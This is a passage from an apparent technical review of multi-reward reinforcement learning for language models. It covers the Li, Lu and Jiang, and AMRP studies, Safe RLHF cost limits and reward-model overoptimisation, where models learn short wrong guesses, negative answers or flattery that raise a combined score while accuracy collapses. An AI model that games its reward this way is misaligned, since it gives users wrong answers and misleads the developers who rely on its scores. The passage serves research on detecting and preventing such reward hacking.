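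Peng and colleagues' solution, RePO, replaces each cost C with max(C, 0) before averaging. The costs in the example become 0 and 5, so their average, 2.5, is over the limit. They tested it on a model that already met the limit on average, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with the average limit did not make this model safer, while training with RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses.

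*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also penalises only costs above the limit, but it averages the costs first, so the penalty in the example is max(−2.5, 0) = 0. It argues that enforcing safety on every response would be brittle because training would depend on the worst violation. RePO partly avoids this problem by averaging the violations. But averaging also means that a finite penalty can leave rare unsafe responses in place, and Peng and colleagues concede that finding a model whose every response is safe may be impossible. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* mentions two intermediate methods, one that replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee and another that constrains the distribution of costs.

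Ba and colleagues make a related argument about differences between prompts, but only for image generators. They sampled 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest attainable rewards varied by prompt. The usual training loss is C minus the weighted sum of rewards, where C is an upper bound shared by all prompts. They argue that when a prompt's highest attainable rewards are low, training towards C pushes the rewards above what any acceptable image could score, which the generator can achieve only by exploiting errors in the reward models.

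The observation about ceilings seems right, but the explanation doesn't work as stated. C is a constant, so it has no effect on the gradient, and using a separate constant for each prompt wouldn't change training either. A loss that stops raising the reward once an image reaches its prompt's ceiling could help, such as the squared distance from a target. But the evidence that ceilings help on their own is weak. Two simple baselines with prompt-specific targets beat the original generator on both of the stronger reward models for 28.25% and 29.84% of images, compared with 26.23% to 29.53% for ordinary weighted sums. The full method did much better, but it also discards unreliable reward models and changes how training matches images to targets.

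### What happens on the way to the optimum

Even an ideal sum can fail if training never reaches its optimum. In the mathematics example, under equal weights, a correct answer with the right format and length scores 3, and a wrong answer with the right format and length, [0, 1, 1], scores 2. A perfect optimiser would therefore learn to solve the problems it can. But format and length are easier to learn than mathematics, so the model tends to learn them first.

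Suppose GRPO samples eight responses, of which seven are [0, 1, 1] and one is [1, 0, 0]. The average score is 1.875, so the only correct response is the only one below average, and training makes it less likely. A response that earned all three points would be reinforced strongly, but such responses may become too rare to matter. If each response has a 25% chance of being correct, about 90% of groups contain at least one correct answer. If the chance is 1%, only about 8% do. When all eight responses are [0, 1, 1], their scores are identical and the group provides no training signal. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* calls this *shortcut lock-in* and blames it for the accuracy collapses it measured.

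The paper's remedy, AMRP, raises the weight of any reward that lags behind the others, fluctuates or has stopped improving. At each step the model still trains on a weighted sum. Changing the weights makes sense if correctness is the only reference reward and the weights are just a means of achieving it. But if the original weights reflected how much the developer values each reward relative to the others, AMRP overrides them, and the policy it finds may not be the best one by the developer's own standard.

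*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* describes another way in which early progress can mislead. The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, and training roughly follows the path through it that increases the proxy fastest. Inside the solid, that path runs straight in the proxy's direction, so any reference at an angle of less than 90° to the proxy also rises. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and continue along that face, and a reference may start to fall in the new direction.

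For example, suppose the cleaning robot's battery lasts for only one room, so it cleans the attic, the bedroom or the kitchen, or does nothing. The proxy weights Ann's rewards [3, 1, 0] and Bob's rewards [0, 1, 3] three to two, which gives [9, 5, 6]. The robot initially chooses each of its four options with probability 0.25.

| Point on the route | Attic | Bedroom | Kitchen | Nothing | Proxy | Ann | Bob |
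|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| First bend | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0 | 7.1 | 1.6 | 1.15 |
| Second bend | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

At first the robot does the extra cleaning in time it used to spend idle, and both people gain. After the first bend it has no idle time left, so it can clean the attic more often only by neglecting the other rooms, and Bob's return falls to zero. The proxy rises throughout. With equal weights, the combined true return rises from 2 to 2.75 and then to 3, where it stays, so there is no loss along this route under the combined-reference definition. The proxy also passes the dominance definition because both of its weights are positive. A developer who trains on a sum can still record Bob's return separately, and would then notice the problem soon after the first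 bend.

The same paper proposes a rule for stopping training before the true return can fall. Training ends when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times what it would be on an unobstructed route, where θ is the largest angle that might separate the proxy from the true reward. With several references, setting θ to the largest of their angles to the proxy keeps all of their returns from falling. Bob's reward is at about 79° to the proxy, and the rule ends the robot's training at the first bend, before his return can fall.

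The rule is cautious, and stopping there gives up some reward. A robot that cleaned the attic with probability 0.55 and otherwise the kitchen would give Ann 1.65 and Bob 1.35, which is better for both. The paper's experiments used random pairs of true and proxy rewards in small simulated environments. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Early stopping prevented every such fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the true return, depending on the environment.

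Bob's final return is zero because the weights favour Ann, and any weighting that does so makes the attic optimal. The learning process explains why he lost only after a period in which everyone gained. It also explains shortcut lock-in, which can happen even with the right weights. Ties and jumps do little harm if the weights are true exchange rates. Better weights don't help a developer who wants one particular mixture, or who values a response by the product of its rewards, because a sum is the wrong function in those cases. Safety compensation needs a different fix, because it comes from averaging over prompts and persists even when helpfulness and harmlessness have separate scores.

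## Experiments in which the combined reward rose while one objective collapsed

Training on a combined reward can fail because the reward ranks the wrong policy highest, or because training never reaches the policy that the reward ranks highest. Three studies from 2026 trained language models on several rewards at once and saw one objective, usually correctness, fall or stay low while the others rose. Two of the studies attribute this to the rule that combines the rewards, but in several of their runs that rule would have given a more accurate policy a higher reward.

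### A model in which the easier reward wins

Li and colleagues define a combined reward as exhibiting *multi-reward hacking* if, for every policy that maximises it, some other policy has a lower combined return and a higher true return. The true reward is a function of the same channels as the combined reward, but training has no access to it. A combined reward can be hackable even if every channel measures exactly what it should.

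Their full model has two channels that each pay 0 or 1, a primary one such as correctness and an auxiliary one such as brevity. The *compatibility* η is the chance that a response satisfies both channels at once. The *success rate* ρ is the chance that an attempt at the primary task succeeds when it doesn't also satisfy the auxiliary channel. The policy chooses among three actions:

- A short guess always earns the brevity point and earns the correctness point with probability η.
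- A worked solution earns both points with probability η, and otherwise earns the correctness point alone with probability ρ.
- A useless response earns nothing.

With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the guess averages 0.1 for correctness and 1 for brevity, and the worked solution averages 0.91 and 0.1. The guess therefore has the higher equal-weight sum, 1.1 compared with 1.01. In general, the guess's sum is higher by (1 − η)(1 − ρ), which is positive unless the channels are perfectly compatible or the worked solution never fails.

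Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then converges to the guess from any starting policy. Their theorem covers every *symmetric* rule (one whose result stays the same when the two channels are swapped) that gives some reward for satisfying one channel and never gives less when a channel improves. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The proof compares the two actions under the same random draw. If the draw brings joint success, both earn the full reward. Otherwise the guess always earns the reward for one channel, while the worked solution earns it only with probability ρ. A higher reward never lowers a response's standardised score, so on average each guess is reinforced more than each worked solution, whatever the current policy is.

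The policy can improve for a while before it gets worse. Suppose it starts with probability 0.5 on the useless response, 0.05 on the guess and 0.45 on the worked solution. The worked solution gains first, because it and the guess both score higher than the useless response and the policy samples it nine times as often as the guess. Once the useless response has almost disappeared, the guess replaces the worked solution. If the true reward weights correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, the true return rises at first and then falls towards 0.19, whereas the worked solution would have earned 0.83.

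The theorem describes the average update, and convergence can be very slow. This example takes about 10,000 updates to put 99% of the probability on the guess, and another example, with η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, takes about a million. The guess is the best policy by the combined reward, so converging to it is not a defect in GRPO.

As in the simplified version of the model, whether the takeover is hacking depends on the true reward. For a weighted sum, the worked solution's lead in true return is

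(1 − η)(ρ · weight on correctness − weight on brevity).

Compatibility changes the size of the loss but not its sign. At ρ = 0.9, the takeover counts as reward hacking if correctness has more than about 53% of the total weight.

### Short guesses and negative answers

Li and colleagues tested the prediction on mathematics problems with two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. The primary reward gives one point for the right final answer. In one setting, a second reward gives a point for a response under 200 tokens (word fragments). In the other setting, the second reward simulates a grader flaw by giving a point whenever the final answer is negative, although the right answer is negative for only about 5% of the problems.

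The table gives the share of unseen problems for which at least one of four attempts was correct.

| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answers, 1.7B | Negative answers, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
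| Smaller of the two rewards | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| Brevity or sign counts only if correct | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

When brevity was added to the reward with equal weight, both models learned to print a number in the answer template and stop after about nine tokens. With the flawed grader, almost every answer was negative.

Perhaps one reward dominates the other because it varies more. *MO-GRPO* (2025) addresses this by normalising each reward separately, so that all contribute evenly, and it outperformed GRPO on bandit problems, machine translation and instruction following. *GDPO* (2026), the variant of GRPO from the previous section, does the same and also normalises the total across the batch. But giving the rewards equal influence doesn't help much if the problem is that one is easier to raise, and MO-GRPO collapsed in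 all four of Li and colleagues' cases.

Their theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO, which treats a brevity point and a correctness point differently within the same group. In exact calculations with ρ = 0.9, groups of eight and the same starting point, MO-GRPO moves to the guess at η = 0.1 but keeps the worked solution at η = 0.2. Separate normalisation may therefore help when the rewards are compatible enough. The negative-answer reward is almost completely incompatible with the correctness reward, since it almost never coincides with a correct answer.

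The failure also appeared when the models wrote programs. The second reward was given to programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did. Under the equal-weight sum, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt fell to 0.000 for the smaller model and 0.108 for the larger, compared with 0.325 and 0.593 after training on correctness alone. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with the flawed grader performed about as well as its correctness-only counterpart for most of the run, then collapsed. It ended with 4.4% of single attempts correct, compared with 70.8% for the counterpart. The sum would therefore have looked safe in a shorter experiment.

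### Why a small weight is not enough

Giving the second reward a weight of only 0.1 did not reliably prevent the collapse. In the worked model, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 make the combined reward rank the answers correctly, with 0.83 for the worked solution and 0.19 for the guess. In the experiments, this weighting stopped the negative answers on the 4B model but not on the 1.7B model, and it failed on both when the second reward was for brevity. Li and colleagues also tried five weights from 0.1 to 0.5 for the negative-answer reward on the 1.7B model, and lower weights only delayed the collapse.

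This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose that none of a group's eight responses is correct and one is short. With a weight of 0.1 on brevity, the short response scores 0.1 and the others 0. The average is 0.0125 and the standard deviation is about 0.033, so the short response's standardised score is about 2.65. With a weight of 0.001, the scores, average and standard deviation all shrink by the same factor, so the standardised score is still about 2.65. If one of the other responses is correct but long, it scores 0.9 at a weight of 0.1. The short wrong response then falls just below the average, and GRPO discourages it. The size of the weight therefore matters only in groups with at least one correct answer, and difficult problems produce few such groups.

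Calculations in the two-channel model support this. With η = 0 and ρ of at least 0.75, any weight on brevity below the weight on correctness is safe. With ρ of 0.2 or less, GRPO converges to the guess even if brevity has a thousandth of the weight and the worked solution starts well ahead. At that weighting, the reward is about 0.2 for the worked solution and 0.001 for the guess, so training ends at the policy with the much lower reward.

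This seems to have happened in the experiments too. After training with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the 1.7B model answered 2.7% of single attempts correctly and gave a negative answer 99.9% of the time, for a combined score of 0.9 × 0.027 + 0.1 × 0.999 = 0.124. The same model trained on correctness alone was right 31.0% of the time and negative 3.6% of the time, for a combined score of 0.283 under the same weights. With brevity as the second objective, training on the combined reward produced a score of 0.239 for the smaller model and 0.280 for the larger, compared with 0.290 and 0.473 after training on correctness alone. In all three failures, the more accurate policy had the higher combined score, but training didn't find it. Li and colleagues define multi-reward hacking only for policies that maximise the combined reward, so these runs are not examples of it.

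It is less clear why the larger model escaped in one setting. It ends up more accurate when trained on correctness, so more of its groups should eventually contain a correct answer. But it started out slightly less accurate (4.9% of single attempts against 6.8%), so the initial success rate can't fully explain the difference.

Training on the smaller of the two rewards failed in three of the four cases, although it looks safer because a short wrong answer then earns nothing. With the flawed grader, the minimum is zero on any problem whose answer is positive, whatever the model does, so about 95% of the problems give the model no reason to stay accurate. With brevity, the minimum rewards responses that are both short and correct, which a developer might want. But the 4B model trained on it produced such responses 20.5% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the gating method in the last row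 of the table, so here too a policy that did better on the reward itself was available.

### Crediting brevity only when the answer is correct

Li and colleagues' gating method, Trust-Anchored Gating, makes the auxiliary reward conditional on the primary one. In the main experiments, a wrong answer receives 0 regardless of length, a correct long answer receives 0.5, and a correct short answer receives 1. A group with no correct answers now provides no training signal, so it can't reinforce the short guess. For the two-channel model, they prove that GRPO converges to the worked solution from any starting policy if ρ > 0 and η < 1.

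With the flawed grader, gating did as well as training on correctness alone. With brevity, it lowered accuracy by three to five percentage points in the table above but shortened responses by 33% on the smaller model and 44% on the larger. Short wrong answers still made up 38.6% of the 1.7B model's responses, compared with about 7% after training on correctness alone, although the overall error rate rose only from 69.0% to 71.8%.

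Under the strict definition, the gated reward and correctness are still a hackable pair, because a change of policy can raise the first while lowering the second. On the 4B model, training on correctness alone produced 50.3% correct responses and an average gated reward of about 0.311. Training on the gated reward produced only 43.8% correct responses, but more of the correct responses were short, which raised the average gated reward to 0.385. The gated return is never above the correctness return and never below half of it, so a change of policy that raises the gated return cannot cut correctness by half or more. The equal-weight sum, by contrast, can rise while correctness falls to zero.

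The developer still has to know which reward is primary. Li and colleagues propose training briefly on each reward alone, measuring how far the model moves from its original behaviour, and choosing the reward that moves it least. They expect an exploitable reward to lead the model to behaviour it almost never showed before. The method picked correctness every time, and on mathematics the auxiliary reward moved the models 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did. But the test measures how unusual the rewarded behaviour is, rather than how much anyone wants it. If the main goal required the model to do something new, the test might choose an easy reward that the model already satisfied.

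The auxiliary rewards were also synthetic, and Li and colleagues knew in advance how compatible each was with correctness. Their method assumes a single primary objective, and they leave multiple primary objectives for future work. Gating is therefore not an obvious solution for the chatbot, because the developer cannot ignore either helpfulness or harmlessness when the other fails.

### Format, length and falling accuracy

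*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* uses rewards that are less artificial. Its mathematics experiments reward the model for accuracy, for putting its reasoning and answer in the required tags, and for staying within a length limit. The length reward stays at its maximum up to 2,800 tokens and falls to zero at 3,000, where generation stops. A very short response gets the same length reward as one of 2,000 tokens, but it is sure to finish before the cutoff and close its tags.

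With equal weights on accuracy, format and length, the average total reward of Qwen3-4B-Instruct rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between training steps 35 and 40, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined reward for format and length rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of 2. Responses became much shorter, and wrong answers with perfect format and length came to dominate, as in the previous section's example with seven such answers and one correct answer.

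The table compares AMRP, the paper's method for adjusting the weights during training, with several alternatives. Scores are averages out of 100 over three sets of competition problems. DRBO is an earlier adaptive method, and the version tested here puts more weight on rewards that have recently improved. All rows use GRPO except the one marked GDPO.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Plain mean |
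|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 80.1 |
| DRBO | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| Equal weights with GDPO | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 74.9 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Compared with equal-weight training, AMRP raises accuracy from 37.5 to 60.7 but lowers the unweighted mean of accuracy, format and length from 75.4 to 66.8. If the developer valued the three equally, AMRP would have made the model worse. Assuming format and length have equal true weights, AMRP improves on equal-weight training only if accuracy has more than about 51% of the total weight, and on DRBO only if it has more than about 73%. A developer who wants a model to solve mathematics problems would presumably give accuracy enough weight to pass both thresholds, but this result isn't evidence that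 AMRP balances rewards better in general.

Even by its own standard, the plain mean, the equal-weight run does poorly, as two other runs in the table beat it on all three criteria. GDPO reaches almost the same mean as that run, with accuracy 15 points higher. This fits the idea that separate normalisation helps when rewards are compatible, since a correct answer can easily have the right format too. Much of the accuracy collapse under GRPO is therefore due to where training got stuck.

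The results come from single runs, and some of AMRP's lead comes from only a few problems. The hardest test set contains 30 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, each repeated 32 times. Since the model always picked its most likely next token, the repetition adds little information. AMRP raised accuracy on this set from the untrained model's 26.0% to 32.0%, a gain of about two problems. The default hyperparameters gave the highest average accuracy of the settings tried, and two other settings ended slightly below the untrained model.

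The paper found a similar pattern when models answered questions from retrieved passages, with one reward for correctness and one for citations. In one example, the passages contained the answer, "Rob Davies", but the model wrote a fluent, properly cited description of the Department of Trade and Industry without naming him. On one of the question sets, equal-weight training raised Llama-3.1-8B's citation score from 38.9 to 71.7 but lowered its correctness score from 21.7 to 14.8. AMRP reached 77.0 for citations and 65.3 for correctness. In a third set of experiments, on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, the rewards were highly correlated and equal weights raised all three.

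### Nine ways of combining the rewards

A collapse under one method might mean only that the method is bad, so Lu and Jiang (2026) compared nine established methods in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*. Five combine the rewards into one score, and four combine the separate gradients, the directions in which each reward would push the model's parameters. They trained small models for accuracy, conciseness and clarity on mathematics problems, and counted it as *interference* when one objective fell from its peak by more than both 15% of its range and a noise threshold while another improved.

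Interference occurred in 19 of 30 runs, counting those that used the paper's own method, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. Eighteen of the 19 were on two Qwen2.5 models, and the other used the ordinary weighted sum on Qwen3-1.7B. When GRPO replaced the main training algorithm, 21 of 30 runs showed interference, divided between the models in much the same way. So neither the weighted sum nor GRPO is necessary for the failure, and the same rule for combining rewards can cause it on one model but not another.

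Accuracy might have fallen anyway, because reinforcement learning is unstable even with one reward. To check this, Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on accuracy alone. Its accuracy ended at 0.535, compared with 0.359 when the model trained on all three rewards. Accuracy fell 0.059 from its peak with one reward and 0.141 with three, so most of the drop came from training on the rewards together.

Their theory starts from a small training step that multiplies the probability of each response by exp(η · score), where η is now the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. To a first approximation, a response's probability grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average. The average of any single reward therefore changes by

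η · Cov(that reward, the combined score),

with the covariance taken over the model's own responses to a prompt and averaged over prompts. For example, in a group of seven well-formatted wrong answers that score 2 and one plain correct answer that scores 1, the covariance between correctness and the total is about −0.11, and a small step lowers accuracy.

This helps explain what Laidlaw and colleagues' correlation condition can achieve. Optimizing a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the reference policy will usually improve the true reward at first, but the covariance changes as the policy moves. In Li and colleagues' model, correctness and the total reward both rise while the useless response disappears. Of the two remaining actions, the guess has the higher total reward but the lower correctness, so the covariance between correctness and the total reward is negative from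 then on.

The measured covariances explain only some of the declines. On instruction-following tasks, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the score on about 42% of prompts and ended slightly lower. But accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from about 0.50 to 0.36 even though its covariance was almost never negative. In an experiment on summarising news articles, coverage fell from 0.241 to 0.054 as summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four, yet its covariance was negative on only 1.9% of prompts. Faithfulness rose, presumably because four tokens leave little room for a false claim. Lu and Jiang attribute the mismatch to the fact that the law covers only one small step at a time. They also suggest that training stalls more easily when a model gives little probability to the best response, but this rests on a sufficient condition for convergence, so a model that violates the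 condition need not stall.

Their method, COVER, raises the weight of any objective whose covariance falls below a target. At the highest target, final accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 0.358 to 0.435, still well below the accuracy reached by training on accuracy alone, and conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. By then accuracy had 74% of the total weight. COVER couldn't prevent the collapse in summary coverage.

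### Which of these collapses count as hacking

In the worked model, equal-weight training moves the policy from the worked solution, which scores 0.91 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, to the guess, which scores 0.1 for correctness and 1 for brevity. Neither dominates the other. Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the definition and on whether brevity is a reference reward or only a reward used in training.

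| Definition | Correctness and brevity are both references | Correctness is the only reference |
|---|---|---|
| Combined-reference | hacking if correctness has more than about 53% of the weight | hacking |
| Dominance | not hacking | hacking |
| No-loss | hacking | hacking |

If brevity is only a channel, the guess gets no credit for being shorter, so the worked solution dominates it. The proxy still ranks the guess higher, and all three definitions agree because each reduces to the original one with a single true reward. Negative answers are also only a channel, since nobody wants an answer to be negative for its own sake. Brevity is harder to classify because readers do value short answers, though probably not short wrong ones. This suggests that the real reference is brevity among correct answers, which the gate rewards.

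If both are references, the no-loss definition also counts gating, the fix, as reward hacking. Gating moves the policy from the guess to the worked solution, which raises the gated reward from 0.1 to 0.505 but lowers brevity from 1 to 0.1. The definition also counts AMRP as hacking whenever its current weights favour the change, because AMRP trades about 25 points each of format and length for accuracy.

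The dominance definition has the opposite weakness. An equal-weight sum of all the references can never be hackable under it, however badly training turns out. In the mathematics experiments, equal-weight training ended at a policy that two others beat on accuracy, format and length, but the sum ranked both of them higher. The same is probably true of brevity on Qwen3-4B. Equal-weight training made every response short and 20.7% of them correct, while gating made 33.2% of responses both short and correct. Replacing the gated model's long responses with short guesses would give a policy whose responses are all short and at least 33.2% correct. That policy dominates the one training found and has a higher total. A dominated policy is the worst outcome the definition can describe, but the fault here lies in training, so the proxy still counts as unhackable.

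Whether these results count as reward hacking also depends on the baseline, and each study uses a different one. Li and colleagues mainly compare the collapsed models with models trained on correctness alone. Compared with the untrained Qwen3-4B, equal-weight training with brevity raised single-attempt accuracy from 4.9% to 20.7% and short responses from 1.1% to 100%, so both reference rewards rose. The untrained model's responses averaged 497 tokens under a limit of 512, and many were probably cut off before giving an answer. Lu and Jiang measure the fall from a run's own peak, but accuracy on the mathematics problems still ended 0.34 above its starting level. The looser definition requires the true return to fall below the reference policy's, so neither result is hacking under it, even if correctness is the only reference reward. Equal-weight training on format and length does count if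 accuracy is the reference reward, because average accuracy fell from 55.9 to 37.5. Training Llama-3.1-8B with the flawed grader also counts, because single-attempt accuracy fell from 55.1% to 6.1%.

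## Helpfulness, harmlessness and references that are themselves imperfect measures

In the mathematics experiments, a program could compare each answer with the correct one, but no program can check helpfulness or harmlessness this way. Developers instead ask people to judge a sample of responses, train a *reward model* to predict those judgements, and use its scores as the references. These scores are estimates, so they can rise without the responses becoming more helpful or less harmful.

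Suppose the chatbot starts at policy B (7 for helpfulness, 7 for harmlessness) and training raises its user ratings. People might call any of these four results reward hacking.

| What happened | New policy | Real qualities | Learned scores | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer wanted weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the ratings used them | A | 9 and 2 | 9 and 2 | none needed, by the developer's standard |
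| The developer wanted equal weights, but the ratings used 0.9 and 0.1 | A | 9 and 2 | 9 and 2 | different weights |
| The ratings also rewarded flattery | D | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 | ratings that ignore flattery |
| The helpfulness model overrated confident responses | E | 6 and 7 | 9 and 7 | a better measure of helpfulness |

Two of these developers end up with the same chatbot and the same scores, and differ only in what they wanted beforehand. Policy E poses a different problem because the references themselves are wrong. On the learned scores, E dominates A, B and D, so the front is E and C (2 and 9). On the real qualities, B dominates E and the front is A, B and C, so overrating E removes two good policies from the front and adds a bad one.

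### Two sets of judgements

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) analysed helpfulness and harmlessness as competing objectives. They collected separate comparisons for each (*Constitutional AI*, 2022). For the harmlessness set, crowdworkers wrote prompts intended to provoke harmful responses (red teaming). A model trained on both sets was significantly more harmless than one trained on helpfulness alone.

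The two sets of comparisons conflict because a refusal tends to win on harmlessness and lose on helpfulness. If a single reward model learns from both, its trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness depends partly on how many comparisons of each kind the developer happened to collect.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked crowdworkers to rank the same responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. When a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer can rank higher on helpfulness while a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness. The crowdworkers also labelled each response safe or unsafe, and a response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. Some of the disagreement about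 overall preferences may therefore have been about how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness.

The conflict doesn't affect every prompt. A recipe, for example, can be both helpful and safe. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced this way of labelling, found no significant correlation between the learned helpfulness score and the safety label. Helpfulness and safety can still conflict sharply on dangerous requests even if they are only weakly correlated across all responses.

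The cost model, which scores harm, learns which of two responses is more harmful and whether each is safe, with zero as the boundary. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they limited the average cost instead, which allows safety compensation.

They trained Alpaca-7B, a small model, in three rounds and collected new comparisons in each. Human labellers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, and 2.45% of the final model's. A model that refused every request would do even better on this measure, so the helpfulness results matter too. In human comparisons, the final model gained 363.86 Elo points for helpfulness and 237.98 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, it should beat the original about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.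 Since both improved, we can call the final model better without deciding how to weigh one against the other. However, many of the evaluation prompts were chosen to test safety, so the results don't show how often the model refuses ordinary requests.

Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did less well than the adjustable weight, according to GPT-4's comparisons of the responses.

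The limit on average cost doesn't make better policies available, though. With the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the best policy under such a limit is also best for some fixed weight on cost, so the advantage must come from something else. The adjustable weight may have reached a value that the seven trials missed, or training may have taken a better path. GPT-4's judgements may also have differed from the learned scores.

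### Limits on a learned cost

Later work has tried to make the limit more reliable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and proposes a version that does. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies training with one primary objective and a minimum requirement for each of several others. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates a response.

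These methods set their limits on learned scores. An average learned cost below zero doesn't guarantee that responses are harmless, because the cost model makes mistakes. The unified cost model that Dai and colleagues used for evaluation correctly classified 85.83% of test responses as safe or unsafe. Suppose half of a chatbot's responses are harmful, and the cost model misclassifies about 14% of both the harmful and the harmless responses. If the developer discards every response the cost model classifies as unsafe, about 14% of the remaining responses are still harmful, although all of them have a learned cost below zero.

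The human labellers found a much lower rate, 2.45%. Training does more than discard responses, and each round's new labels gave the cost model a chance to correct earlier mistakes. But establishing the lower rate required human labels, because the learned cost can't be used to detect its own errors.

### Overoptimising a learned score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training over-optimises a learned score. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of responses, then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

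The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the learned score kept rising. One way to optimise is *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest learned score. For this method, they found that

gold score = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses, and returns to zero at d = 4. Gao and colleagues proposed this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

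Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Penalising the KL divergence didn't produce a higher gold score at the same divergence, so it acted like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The experiment measures only the gap between two reward models, so it doesn't capture any additional error from human labels that misrepresent what people want.

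Some of the shortfall comes from selecting for noise. Suppose a learned score equals the real quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among responses with a given score, the average real quality is

score × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the noise varies as much as the quality, responses that score 2 have an average real quality of 1. This noise makes progress slower than it looks but never reverses it, because a higher score still means higher quality on average. Gao and colleagues observed reversals, so there must also have been other kinds of error.

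With several references, the right weights on learned scores depend on how accurate the scores are as well as on the exchange rate between the qualities. Suppose the developer values helpfulness and harmlessness equally, the two qualities are independent, and scores are measured from the average. The helpfulness score is exact, but half the variance in the harmlessness score is noise, so a response's expected harmlessness is half its score. One response scores 1 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, and another scores 2.8 and 1. The first has the higher total score, 4 compared with 3.8, but the second has the higher expected real total, 2.8 + 0.5 = 3.3 compared with 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. The developer should therefore give the helpfulness score twice the weight of the harmlessness score, even though the qualities matter equally.

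Small systematic errors can do much more damage than noise. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies proxies that reward a means to a goal as though it were valuable in itself. In a simplified version of its example, the agent gets a reward of 1,000 for reaching the goal but must then spend 999 unrewarded steps getting back, so it averages about 1 per step. If the proxy also gives 50 for each step spent waiting at an intermediate point, an agent that maximises the proxy will wait there and never reach the goal. Its true return falls to zero, although the error is only a twentieth of the goal's reward. A harmlessness score that gave a little credit for each warning might similarly favour responses made up mostly of warnings.

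Developers often combine several learned or rule-based scores into a *composite* reward, which training can also overoptimise. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) built a composite from features such as length, repetition and relevance, and tested whether it rose with a gold score during training. In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues proposed a way to stop before the composite and the gold score diverge. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), a developer using their method first finds each reward's *proxy point*, the value beyond which raising it no longer improves the true evaluation. The developer then trains a policy to reach these values while staying as close as possible to the reference policy.

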